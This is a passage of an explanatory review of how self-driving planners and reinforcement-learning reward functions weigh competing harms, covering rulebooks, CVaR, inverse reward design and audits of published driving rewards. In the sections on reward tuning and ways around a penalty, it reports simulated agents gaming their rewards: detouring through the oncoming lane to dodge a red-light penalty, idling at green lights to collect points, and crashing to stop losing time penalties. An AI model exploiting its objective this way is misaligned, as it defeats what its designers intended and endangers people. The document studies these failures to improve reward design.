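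The limits also apply to averages, so an agent can offset a rare catastrophe with many uneventful trips. A cap of 2.5 on average severity allows the car to swerve, although one swerve in 50 hits a cyclist. In another driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires set a cost limit of 25 per run. An agent with a limit on its average cost kept the average at 24.4 but exceeded 25 in 36 percent of runs, averaging 46 in those runs. When training penalized only the cost above 25, the agent exceeded the limit in 9 percent of runs, averaging 31 in those runs, and earned about 2 percent less reward.

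### Strict priority

Designers who would rather not put a number on a cyclist's injury can rank the harms instead. Policies are then compared on the most important harm, and the next one is used only to break ties. This is called a *lexicographic* objective because dictionaries sort words in a similar way, by first letter and then by second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it step by step, starting with all policies, keeping those that do best on the first objective, then keeping the best of those on the second, and so on down the list.

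In the example, the car's choice depends on which harm is ranked first. If hitting a cyclist is ranked first, the car brakes, because braking never hits one. If hitting the object or causing a rear-end collision is ranked first, the car swerves. Of the six possible rankings, two lead to braking and four to swerving.

Ranking harms in a strict order, with the worst first, causes trouble when two actions differ only slightly in the worst harm. Suppose ordinary braking has a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist. Braking at full force would reduce this to 9 in a million but raise the chance of being struck from behind from 5 to 90 percent. If hitting a cyclist counts as 100 units of harm and being struck from behind counts as 5, full force prevents 0.0001 units of expected harm to cyclists and adds 4.25 units from behind. A car that follows the strict order would still brake at full force,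 because doing so slightly reduces the risk to cyclists.

The usual fix is to allow some slack, so that policies within a set distance of the best count as tied. This stops tiny differences from deciding the outcome, but a small change in the slack can now reverse the car's choice. Suppose the car's priorities, in order, are to avoid hitting the cyclist, the object, and then a rear-end collision. If the slack for the cyclist is 1.9 percentage points, swerving is too far from the best, and the car brakes. If the slack is 2 points, the two actions tie on risk to the cyclist, so the car chooses by the risk of hitting the object, and swerves. A designer who didn't want to say how bad a cyclist's injury is now has to say how much extra risk to a cyclist is negligible, which isn't obviously an easier question.

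Strict priority is also harder to learn. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) explain in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier approaches to such tasks were rules of thumb without guarantees, and that the Bellman equation, the recursion behind many reinforcement learning methods, does not apply to them. Some of these approaches failed to reach the goal at all.

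### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, described a looser ranking that they used in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each outcome gets a score for how badly it violates each rule in a *rulebook*. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-ranked rule. When each rule ranks strictly above or below every other, this is the lexicographic order, but designers can also give two rules equal rank or leave them unranked.

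If the rules against hitting the object and hitting the cyclist are not ranked against each other, and no rule ranks above them, then neither braking nor swerving is better under the rulebook, because each does worse on one of the two rules. Whoever builds the planning software then has to choose. If the two rules have equal rank, the designer may combine them in a weighted sum, but that again requires a ratio of severities.

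The scores can also reflect severity. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision at least slows down. Uber's test car in Tempe followed no such rule, and slowed only gently once it could no longer prevent the crash. A rulebook also never rules out every action, whereas the 1 percent limit in the example did. If all the outcomes are terrible, the car must still "choose the least catastrophic option".

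In one experiment, Censi and colleagues fed a car's planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly toward the car. The car was traveling at 9.5 m/s (21 mph) and could not stop in time. When the top rule scored every collision by the car's speed at impact, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When the rules ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than others, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

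The second rulebook accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault. This has some merit, since the driver in the opposite lane had done nothing wrong. But a planner that ranks fault above severity will sometimes choose the worse crash.

nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen ranked groups. They thought that only human safety had a settled place, at the top, and that regulators should set the other safety priorities after a public debate. That would not settle the example, because hitting a cyclist and being struck from behind can both injure people.

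Later work has made the ranking more complete, but the order is still debatable. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a variant that makes every rule comparable with every other, so a car can always pick the "lesser evil". *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark with rulebooks, notes that different situations need different orders and presents its own orders only as reference baselines.

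### Looking at the worst cases

A 2 percent chance of a harm of severity 100 has the same expected harm as a certain harm of severity 2. A designer who considers the first one worse can give extra weight to the most severe outcomes.

*Value at risk* captures relative severity badly. At the 95 percent level, it is the smallest number that severity stays at or below at least 95 percent of the time. This is zero for swerving, because 97 percent of swerves end without a collision, and 10 for braking. A car that minimizes value at risk therefore swerves, even if the severity of hitting the cyclist is a million. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rejects the measure for this reason and uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead.

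Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average severity over the worst share *t* of outcomes. For a harm *X*, it is the smallest value of *b* + E[max(*X* − *b*, 0)] / *t* over all choices of *b*. With braking, the worst 5 percent of outcomes are all collisions with the object, so the CVaR is 10. With swerving, the worst 5 percent consist of 2 percent with severity 100, 1 percent with severity 10 and 2 percent with no harm, so the CVaR is (2 + 0.1) / 0.05 = 42. A car that minimizes CVaR therefore brakes.

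The measures come apart further if the cyclist is less likely to be there:

| Chance that swerving hits the cyclist | Measure | Braking | Swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Expected harm | 1.25 | 2.1 | Brake |
| 2% | Value at risk, 95% | 10 | 0 | Swerve |
| 2% | CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 42 | Brake |
| 0.5% | Expected harm | 1.25 | 0.6 | Swerve |
| 0.5% | Value at risk, 95% | 10 | 0 | Swerve |
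| 0.5% | CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 12 | Brake |

When the chance of hitting the cyclist is 0.5 percent, a car that minimizes CVaR causes about twice as much expected harm as it needs to. Over a thousand such situations, it would spare five cyclists but cause about 140 more collisions of other kinds. Some people would make that trade deliberately, but they could express their values more plainly by giving the cyclist a higher severity.

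CVaR also excludes outcomes outside the tail. If the chance of being struck from behind rose from 5 to 50 percent, the expected harm of braking would rise to 3.5, well above that of swerving. The CVaR of braking would still be 10, because the worst 5 percent of outcomes would still be collisions with the object. A car that minimizes CVaR could therefore cause many mild rear-end collisions without changing its score.

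Current driving software often combines average and worst-case measures. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks possible paths by their average score, minus a penalty for how far the worst cases fall below that average and another for instability. The car's choice then depends as much on the weight given to the worst-case penalty as on the severities. Without the instability penalty, and with a 0.5 percent chance of hitting the cyclist, the car swerves if that weight is below about 0.25 and brakes if it is above.

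#### A precaution that looks good in the worst case

A worst-case measure can favor a precaution that raises expected harm. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching pedestrians on a sidewalk at 15 m/s. If the car keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps in front of it is 0.1 percent. If it slows slightly, some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance rises to 1 percent. The severity, measured as the square of the impact speed, falls from 225 to 175.

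Slowing down therefore raises the expected harm from 0.225 to 1.75, almost eightfold, but improves the worst case. A car that compares only worst cases ranks slowing down above keeping speed.

Two other options in the example, stopping hard and moving a meter sideways, avoid the pedestrians. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road. But the example's four rules cover only pedestrians, lane keeping, traffic flow and comfort, not oncoming cars or cars behind. The sideways move is therefore penalized only for violating lane keeping, and the hard stop only for some discomfort and delay. The omission is not an error, because the invented scene contains no other cars, but a planner that used those four rules on a real road could repeat the Romanian crash.

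*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a car merging between two others on a highway. Its rules, from highest to lowest priority, limit front and rear collisions, how hard the driver behind has to brake, the gaps between the cars, and discomfort. Each rule has a threshold, and the planner counts only the risk above it, max(risk − threshold, 0). Once a rule is within its threshold, the planner moves on to the next one, so it does not give up everything else for a tiny gain on the top rule.

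The threshold for the driver behind was an average braking rate of 2.75 m/s² over the worst 10 percent of simulated cases. The first plan exceeded it by 0.28 m/s². The planner searched for about 50 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to simulate the other drivers, and found a more comfortable plan that met all three safety rules.

The rules still barely account for severity. The collision rule measures how far the vehicles would overlap, in meters, but not how fast they would be moving. The risk estimates also come from a fixed set of 200 simulated cases. A collision with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear in none of them about 82 percent of the time, and the planner would then treat it as impossible.

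### Rare harms missing from the data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows the same weakness in a simulated driving task. A short route crosses three dangerous cells of a grid and ends in a crash on about 27 percent of drives, while a longer route is safe. The agents plan from a fixed set of recorded data. An agent that minimizes CVaR takes the safe route once it has the crash probability. But if the data contains no crash, it estimates that probability as zero, so its estimated worst outcomes include no crash and it takes the short route.

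The proposed remedy is to keep a range of probabilities that fit the data and plan for the pessimistic end. An agent that did this took the safe route throughout.

The remedy also works in the brake-or-swerve example. If the true rate of hitting a cyclist is 2 percent, there is a 13 percent chance that the car's records would show 100 swerves and no cyclist hit. An agent that sees this record and assumes the rate is zero calculates a CVaR of 2 for swerving, so it swerves. By the rule of three, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. A cautious agent uses that rate, calculates a CVaR of 62, and brakes. It would need about 750 swerves without hitting a cyclist before it chose to swerve, or about 260 if it minimized expected harm instead of CVaR.

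### When the severity is uncertain

The cyclist's severity of 100 was invented, and a real designer may not know the true value within a factor of two. The designer can still work out how low it would have to be to change the decision. If the severity is *s*, the expected harm of swerving is 0.1 + 0.02*s*, which equals the 1.25 for braking at a break-even value of *s* = 57.5. A designer who is confident that the severity is above 57.5 can choose braking without knowing whether it is 80 or 300. The break-even value also depends on the probabilities, and would rise to 115 if the chance of hitting the cyclist were 1 percent instead of 2.

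When the plausible values of *s* lie on both sides of the break-even point, the choice depends on how the car handles uncertainty. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 20 or 90. The expected harm of swerving is then 0.5 or 1.9, with an average of 1.2, slightly below the 1.25 for braking. A car that minimizes average harm would swerve, as it would if *s* were known to be 55, while one that minimizes worst-case harm would brake.

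Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way to find out which values are plausible. Their idea is to treat the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and to interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behavior in the training environment:

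P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in training)

Here *β* stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer tested the car only on roads without cyclists and gave collisions with cyclists zero weight in the reward. A weight of 20 or 90 would have produced the same driving in those tests, because there were no cyclists to hit. The zero is therefore no evidence that cyclists don't matter, and the car should be as uncertain about the severity of hitting one as it was before it received the reward.

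The car still has to act on that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample plausible rewards and choose the plan that does best under the least favorable one. They tested this in a grid world whose designer had trained a robot on dirt and grass but forgotten about lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that planned cautiously mostly went around it.

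#### Worse than what?

Planning for the worst case has a defect that ordinary averaging does not. The planner has to measure each action against some reference, and the choice of reference can decide the outcome. With cyclist severities of 20 and 90, the results are:

| Harm measured relative to | Braking, worst case | Swerving, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1.25 | 1.9 | Brake |
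| Braking | 0 | 0.65 | Brake |
| Swerving | 0.75 | 0 | Swerve |

Whichever of the two actions serves as the reference is chosen, because it scores zero under every possible severity while the other scores worse than zero under at least one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared several references. One of them, the starting position, makes an uncertain robot stay where it is. That suits a slow robot on a grid, but a car that stops on a freeway becomes a hazard. The best reference in their tests was the robot's average behavior in training, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also concede that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things too, such as a giant pot of gold. The follow-up paper *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways to plan cautiously, including planning for the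 worst case and comparing with a baseline.

A milder form of caution subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such a penalty for language models trained on people's ratings of their answers. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the cautious reward is the mean minus the variance divided by 2*k*, where *k* is the strength of a second penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the example, the harm from swerving has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.49, so the car brakes if *k* is below about 4.9 and swerves if it is above. The paper presents the lack of separate tuning for caution as an advantage. But *k* then sets both the level of caution and how close the model stays to its starting point, and a value that suits one may be wrong for the other.

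### Hazards that nobody listed

This caution applies only to harms already in the objective. Suppose the designer's list includes the object, with an uncertain severity *a*, and the rear-end collision, with an uncertain severity *b*, but omits the cyclist. The expected harm is then 0.1*a* + 0.05*b* for braking and 0.01*a* for swerving. Swerving has the lower expected harm for every positive *a* and *b*, so the car swerves however pessimistic its severity estimates are. More pessimistic estimates make swerving look better by a larger margin.

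The same applies to uncertain probabilities. The cautious agent in the grid task avoided cells where it had never recorded a crash, but its designers had told it that crashes were possible.

Inverse reward design does a little better with hazards that nobody listed. In the harder version of the lava test, the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers from its sensors for each patch of ground. It still avoided much of the lava, because the numbers looked different from those for dirt and grass and it was unsure how the designer would have scored them. Both this robot and the one that took the reward literally did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into one of the familiar types. The classifier was likely to label some of the lava as "target" for the literal robot, and the cautious robot found it harder to work out what to be unsure about when the terrain had already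 been sorted. A cautious machine may still avoid an unlisted hazard that looks strange, but this is less likely once its perception software has classified the hazard as something familiar.

The method also needs the true reward to be among the candidates, at least approximately. If the robot saw only the color of the ground, and the candidates were weighted sums of red, green and blue, there might be no candidate that penalized only lava.

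### Penalties for side effects

Another way to deal with unlisted harms is to penalize the machine for changing the world more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent can still reach each possible state. If the agent needs *N* steps to reach a state, that state's reachability is *γ*ᴺ for some *γ* slightly below 1. With *γ* = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. The objective penalizes the agent for losing reachability compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if it had done nothing. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals.

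A reachability penalty applies when a car injures a cyclist, because the car cannot return to a state in which the cyclist is unhurt. It applies even if nobody thought of cyclists, which is an advantage over the other methods, but the car's model of the world must represent cyclists and their injuries. The car can't undo a dent in a bumper either, and reachability alone doesn't indicate which loss is worse. To account for the difference, a designer must weight the states by severity.

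The penalty also discourages useful actions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favors for one team that could harm an absent team. In cases set up as traps, a penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the requesting teams' success fell by the same amount. Feedback about errors caused by earlier actions looked more promising because it helped the agents keep granting favors in safer ways.

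The designer usually picks the size of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead describes a method that adjusts it during use and guarantees a limit on the rate of violations. Such a limit has the same weakness as the limit on collisions of any kind, unless the definition of a violation takes severity into account.

The main objection is that doing nothing can also cause harm. Suppose that carrying straight on would hit the object half the time, for an expected harm of 5. If the car is penalized only for harm that it adds to this baseline, the penalty is zero for carrying on, 0.25 for braking (from rear-end collisions) and 2 for swerving (from hitting the cyclist). The car therefore carries on, although braking would reduce the total expected harm to 1.25. A separate penalty for hitting the object would correct this, but the method would still not guard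 against harms from inaction that nobody had listed. Attainable utility preservation may even discourage a rescue, because it also penalizes large changes for the better.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a machine in motion. For a car it could mean holding the current speed or letting go of the pedals, and for a walking robot it could mean falling over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a different baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. This baseline makes more sense for a machine whose inaction is dangerous, provided the human has time to decide. The few seconds that Cruise's remote staff needed to connect in San Francisco would be too long for a car choosing between braking and swerving.

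## Reviews of reward functions in published research

Most of the methods in the previous section need someone to decide how bad a crash is compared with other outcomes, such as a delay. Researchers who train simulated cars by reinforcement learning make this decision when they choose how many points to deduct for a collision. Anyone who has the whole reward function can work out which trade-offs it rewards.

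### Crashing halfway or staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) audited the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten to examine more closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, time step, discounting and rules for ending a drive, so they asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

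"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines ten published reward functions for self-driving cars. Its simplest test compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer that the car stay parked. Nine of the ten functions were described in enough detail to score both drives, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

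Under a reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019, a car can score higher by driving and then crashing than by staying parked. At 5 m/s (11 mph), the car earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so it makes up the 10-point penalty for a collision in about 0.2 seconds. If it drives for 25 seconds and then crashes, it scores about 1,215, while a car that stays parked until the 50-second time limit scores −50. A collision also ends the drive, and the loss of any points the car would have earned afterward is a much stronger reason to avoid a crash than the 10-point penalty, but it gives the car no reason to stay parked.

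### The indifference point

A reward function can pass this test and still reward very dangerous driving. Isele and colleagues wrote one for crossing intersections in which the car gains 1 point for getting across, loses 10 for a collision and loses a little for every moment it takes. Waiting scores better than crashing, but a policy that crashes on one attempt in eleven scores better than one that never sets off, because ten successes cancel out the crash and the waiting car keeps losing points for time.

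Knox and colleagues therefore calculate an *indifference point*, the crash rate at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. Let *p* be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose that all the others end in a crash halfway. At the indifference point,

score for parking = *p* × score for success + (1 − *p*) × score for a crash.

The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the full distance and a failed one covers half of it, so

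distance per crash = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 if it succeeds, parking scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 50 for the progress made minus a penalty of 200, or −150. It takes 1.5 successful trips to make up for a crash, so the indifference point, where driving and parking score the same, is (1.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 20 km per crash, and a car that crashes every 21 km scores better than a parked one.

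When the reward is proportional to distance, dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometer gives the indifference point, the distance at which the reward cancels out the penalty. The car earns 10 points per kilometer, so a penalty of 200 cancels out 20 km of driving. Americans drive roughly 800,000 km (about 500,000 miles) per police-reported crash, and the penalty would have to be 8 million to move the indifference point to that distance.

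| Penalty for a crash | Score for a crash halfway | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | None: even a certain crash beats parking |
| 50 | 0 | 5 km per crash |
| 200 | −150 | 20 km per crash |
| 10,000 | −9,950 | 1,000 km per crash |
| 8,000,000 | −7,999,950 | 800,000 km per crash |

Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. The estimate of the teenager's crash rate is rough, and it counts only crashes reported to the police, while a reward function usually penalizes every scrape. But unreported scrapes can't account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine functions was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that it should not be held to the standards of real roads.

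The strictest function came from a system called LeTS-Drive. It subtracts 1 point per second and, for a collision at *v* meters per second, 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) points. The penalty for a crash at 5 m/s is 25,500 points, the same as for about seven hours of delay. This function at least penalizes fast crashes much more than slow ones. But the penalty is the same for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a fixed obstacle, so a car that had to hit one or the other at the same speed would have no reason to choose the obstacle.

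### Would a large penalty stop a car from learning?

Knox and colleagues anticipate the objection that penalties in the millions would keep a car from learning to drive. A car that has just started to learn crashes constantly. If it loses 8 million points for each crash and gains 100 for a completed trip, it will quickly learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs.

They reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its full value as the car improves. Training can also begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. They argue that the penalty that works best for learning changes with the car's skill, but a crash is equally bad at any skill level, so the reward function should not permanently keep a penalty chosen for a beginner.

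*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) kept its collision penalty small so that the car would not lose points early in training just for starting to drive. The paper also retrained an older planner called Roach with more data in each training step, and on many routes it learned not to drive at all. The car stayed still because Roach's reward gives points for being in the right position and facing the right way, which a stationary car can do. A smaller collision penalty might therefore not have helped.

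The reply is plausible, but it was only a proposal. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to demonstrate that a car can learn from a reward that passes their tests. Even with a rising penalty, training would provide very little evidence about whether a change to the policy made crashes rarer, because at one crash per 800,000 km, a car completes about 80,000 ten-kilometer trips between crashes.

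### The test applied to newer rewards

The audited functions are now several years old, but some recent ones do no better on the same test. *CaRL*, by Jaeger and colleagues, describes a simple reward function in full. The car earns 1 point for each percent of its route it completes, up to 100. Speeding, discomfort and similar faults reduce what it earns. A collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point.

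Completing the route scores 100, staying parked scores 0, and crashing halfway scores 49. On a 1 km route, the car gains enough points in 10 meters to offset the collision penalty, so crashing after 11 meters would score higher than staying parked.

The car still hit pedestrians and vehicles far less often than older planners trained by reinforcement learning, because it also loses the points for the rest of the route when it crashes. It loses 91 points for a collision after a tenth of the route but only 11 after nine-tenths, even if the pedestrian is hurt just as badly.

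Training also *discounts* the future, which means that it counts later rewards for less. In *CaRL*, each tenth of a second of delay takes 1 percent off a reward's value. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

- At its average speed of 16.4 km/h on a 1 km route, the car earns about 0.46 points per second. After discounting, everything it will earn in the future is worth only about 4.6 points.
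- A crash costs those 4.6 points plus the 1-point penalty, or 5.6 in all.
- Waiting for five seconds reduces the 4.6 points by about 40 percent, which costs 1.8 points.

Waiting for a possible obstacle is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is above 1.8/5.6, or about one in three, compared with one in 200 in the earlier braking example.

Another rule in the reward makes the car more careful than this suggests. If a simple forecast shows a collision within one second, the car receives only half the reward for the next 50 seconds. It loses more reward this way than by waiting five seconds, so the reward favors stopping for any danger the forecast detects. But the forecast assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are now, so it would miss a pedestrian standing at the curb who might step out.

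*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) uses a larger penalty. Its cars learn by *self-play*, driving among copies of themselves. In the "careful driver" setting, reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a collision deducts 3 points plus 0.1 for each meter per second of speed. The calculation here assumes a 200-meter trip at 10 m/s, which fits the paper's 20-second limit, and ignores the smaller terms. A crash then deducts 4 points, so the function passes the first test. Its indifference point is (4 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.9 km per crash. Raising that to 800,000 km would require a crash penalty of about 4 million points.

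Speed also makes little difference to the penalty. A crash at 20 m/s has four times the energy of one at 10 m/s, but its penalty is 5 points instead of 4.

Other recent papers use similar values. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same formula for collisions, with the fixed part drawn at random between 0 and 3. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), reaching the goal earns 1 point, a collision subtracts 0.75, and the car may continue afterward. A car that hits something and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than it would score by staying parked.

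A reward function with a bad indifference point can still produce a good driver. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) based its reward on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow, which also deducted at most a few points for a crash. Gigaflow nevertheless reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometers between incidents. A small penalty can be enough when the safest way to drive is also the best way to make progress. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, for instance when a car must decide how long to wait for someone who might step into the road.

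### What the rewards leave out

Knox and colleagues think a driving reward should cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They judged that each of the ten reward functions they closely examined lacked at least one of these, though they admit this judgment is subjective. Most covered progress, time and collisions in some form.

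*CaRL* does not always penalize collisions caused by unneeded braking. In the CARLA simulator, any collision counts against the car, including being hit from behind. In a second simulator, nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues ignored collisions that happened while the car was stationary. They had a good reason, since some vehicles in nuPlan replay recorded trips and will drive into a stopped car. But a car trained this way loses no points if it stops in a live lane and another vehicle hits it, so *R* in the braking rule is zero once the car has stopped.

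Sisask and colleagues left a penalty for driving past stop signs out of their reward function. Their map of Tartu, Estonia, did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, and they didn't want the car to stop at every yield sign. They reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA and found that most were harmless, but in 14 percent the car created a dangerous situation by not stopping. Their reward function also had no term for yielding to pedestrians. In staged tests with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the car drove across in front of the pedestrian 15 percent of the time.

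A reward function can include an outcome but measure it badly. Many rewards, including *CaRL*'s and the one in the worked example, give half the points for covering half the distance. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though they would much rather use the second.

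Designers often fill gaps in a reward function with hints about how to drive, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found clear examples in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed, such as points for staying in the center of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. These hints usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists another common hint, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, but a car can collect this bonus indefinitely by staying parked.

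### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

This process is good at fixing problems the designer can see. Slow driving shows up in every test run, but a crash that happens once in 100,000 km will probably not show up in any. So a designer who adjusts the weights until the driving looks right tends to correct too much caution more often than too little.

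*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a correction to a reward function. The first version gave the car points for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove too conservatively, so the final version rewards high speed and subtracts 1 point for a collision. This change may have been sensible, but it made speed more valuable relative to safety, and a few test drives would not show how it affects rare crashes.

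Knox and colleagues add that the weights may suit only the learning algorithm and training time the designer used while tuning them. They suspect that researchers usually train the final car for longer than the test versions, which gives it more time to find weaknesses in the reward. They accept trial and error if the designer learns something new about good driving from watching the car and changes the reward only to reflect that.

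### Ways around a penalty

Some simulated cars have learned to avoid a penalty without doing what the designer wanted. In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, a red light was a colored line across the lane entering the intersection, and a car lost up to 1 point for crossing it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars swerved into that lane, drove around the line and went through the red light without a penalty.

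Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 percent to the car detouring through the oncoming lane to avoid crossing the line. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define running a red light. The car also lost points for driving against the direction of the road, but at most 0.025 per tenth of a second. If that penalty applied in the oncoming lane, a detour of less than four seconds still lost fewer points than crossing the line. The detouring car still ran the red light and also risked a head-on collision. Sisask and colleagues suggest a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

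Roach, the older planner that Jaeger and colleagues retrained, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Its reward gives points for driving at the right speed, and at a red light the right speed is zero. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, so a car that waited through the green could soon collect points again without the collision risk of driving. Many of the cars stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down when approaching green lights, apparently to improve their chances of catching the next red. On a real road, drivers behind them would not expect either behavior.

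*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct version of the problem in a hypothetical example. An obstacle blocks a car's lane. A human driver would wait, but the car loses points for every moment without progress. If it waits long enough, the lost points exceed the collision penalty, so it scores better by driving into the obstacle.

### Newer ways to set the weights

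Abouelazm and colleagues designed their own reward to avoid this. They arranged its goals in levels, as in the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, but combined them in a weighted sum. Progress and risk have the most weight, driving style has a quarter as much, and comfort has a sixteenth. The risk term subtracts points when the car gets too close to other vehicles, based on how far each vehicle could travel before stopping. Cars trained with this term crashed less often than cars trained without it. The reward also subtracts 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on speed, but nothing for running out of time.

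The car still loses points while it waits, because the style term penalizes any difference from the desired speed. A stationary car loses 0.125 points per step, so without discounting, it loses as many points in 400 steps of waiting as in a crash at top speed. With the 1 percent discount per step that is common in this field, waiting forever would lose only 12.5 points, less than any crash. Whether waiting or crashing scores better therefore depends on the discount, which designers usually choose to make learning easier. The overall weight on collisions also came from trial and error.

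Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money so that nobody has to invent weights. Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death. Some other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright when the car brakes late, would be harder to price.

Another approach is to ask which of two outcomes is better and work out the weights from the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe a way to do this before any car has driven. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of things to measure. The method then invents pairs of drives, described only by their totals on those measures, and a person or a language model chooses the better drive in each pair. The method favors pairs whose ranking depends on which of the plausible weights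 are used, because those choices are the most informative.

To test the method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a known "true" reward and checked whether the learned reward ranked 500 simulated runs in the same order. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. In a highway task, a language model made the choices based on a realistic written description of the goals. The method scored 0.95 when the true reward concerned only speed, but about 0 when it balanced speed against safe distances. Asking a language model to write the reward directly scored 0.27 in the second case. The method scored 0.89 on an insulin task that weighed the cost of treatment against the risk of death, so it can handle some trade-offs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have not yet tested it with people making the choices.

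A reward function can score well on ranking and still have an unreasonable indifference point. In the worked example, penalties of 200 and 8 million both put the successful trip first, parking second and the crash last, although their indifference points differ by a factor of 40,000. The two functions rank parking differently only when it is compared with something like 100 km of driving with one crash, which scores 800 under the first and almost −8 million under the second. A test made up of short drives would not reveal the difference.

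## Simulation experiments that measure both risks

A reward function shows which tradeoffs earn a car more reward, but a car trained on a poor one may still drive well, so researchers also have to observe how the car behaves after training. They mostly do this in simulation where, unlike crash investigators, they can replay the same encounter with and without a precaution. If the harm happens only in the run with the precaution, the precaution caused it.

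A simulation is useful for studying this pattern if it reports the target risk and the countervailing risk separately. These five do:

| Experiment | Where the behavior comes from | Target risk | Countervailing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Computed in advance from a model, with costs tuned largely by hand | Near-collisions that were going to happen anyway | Near-collisions that the system causes |
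| Driving over potholes | Learned by trial and error | Wheel damage | Being struck from behind |
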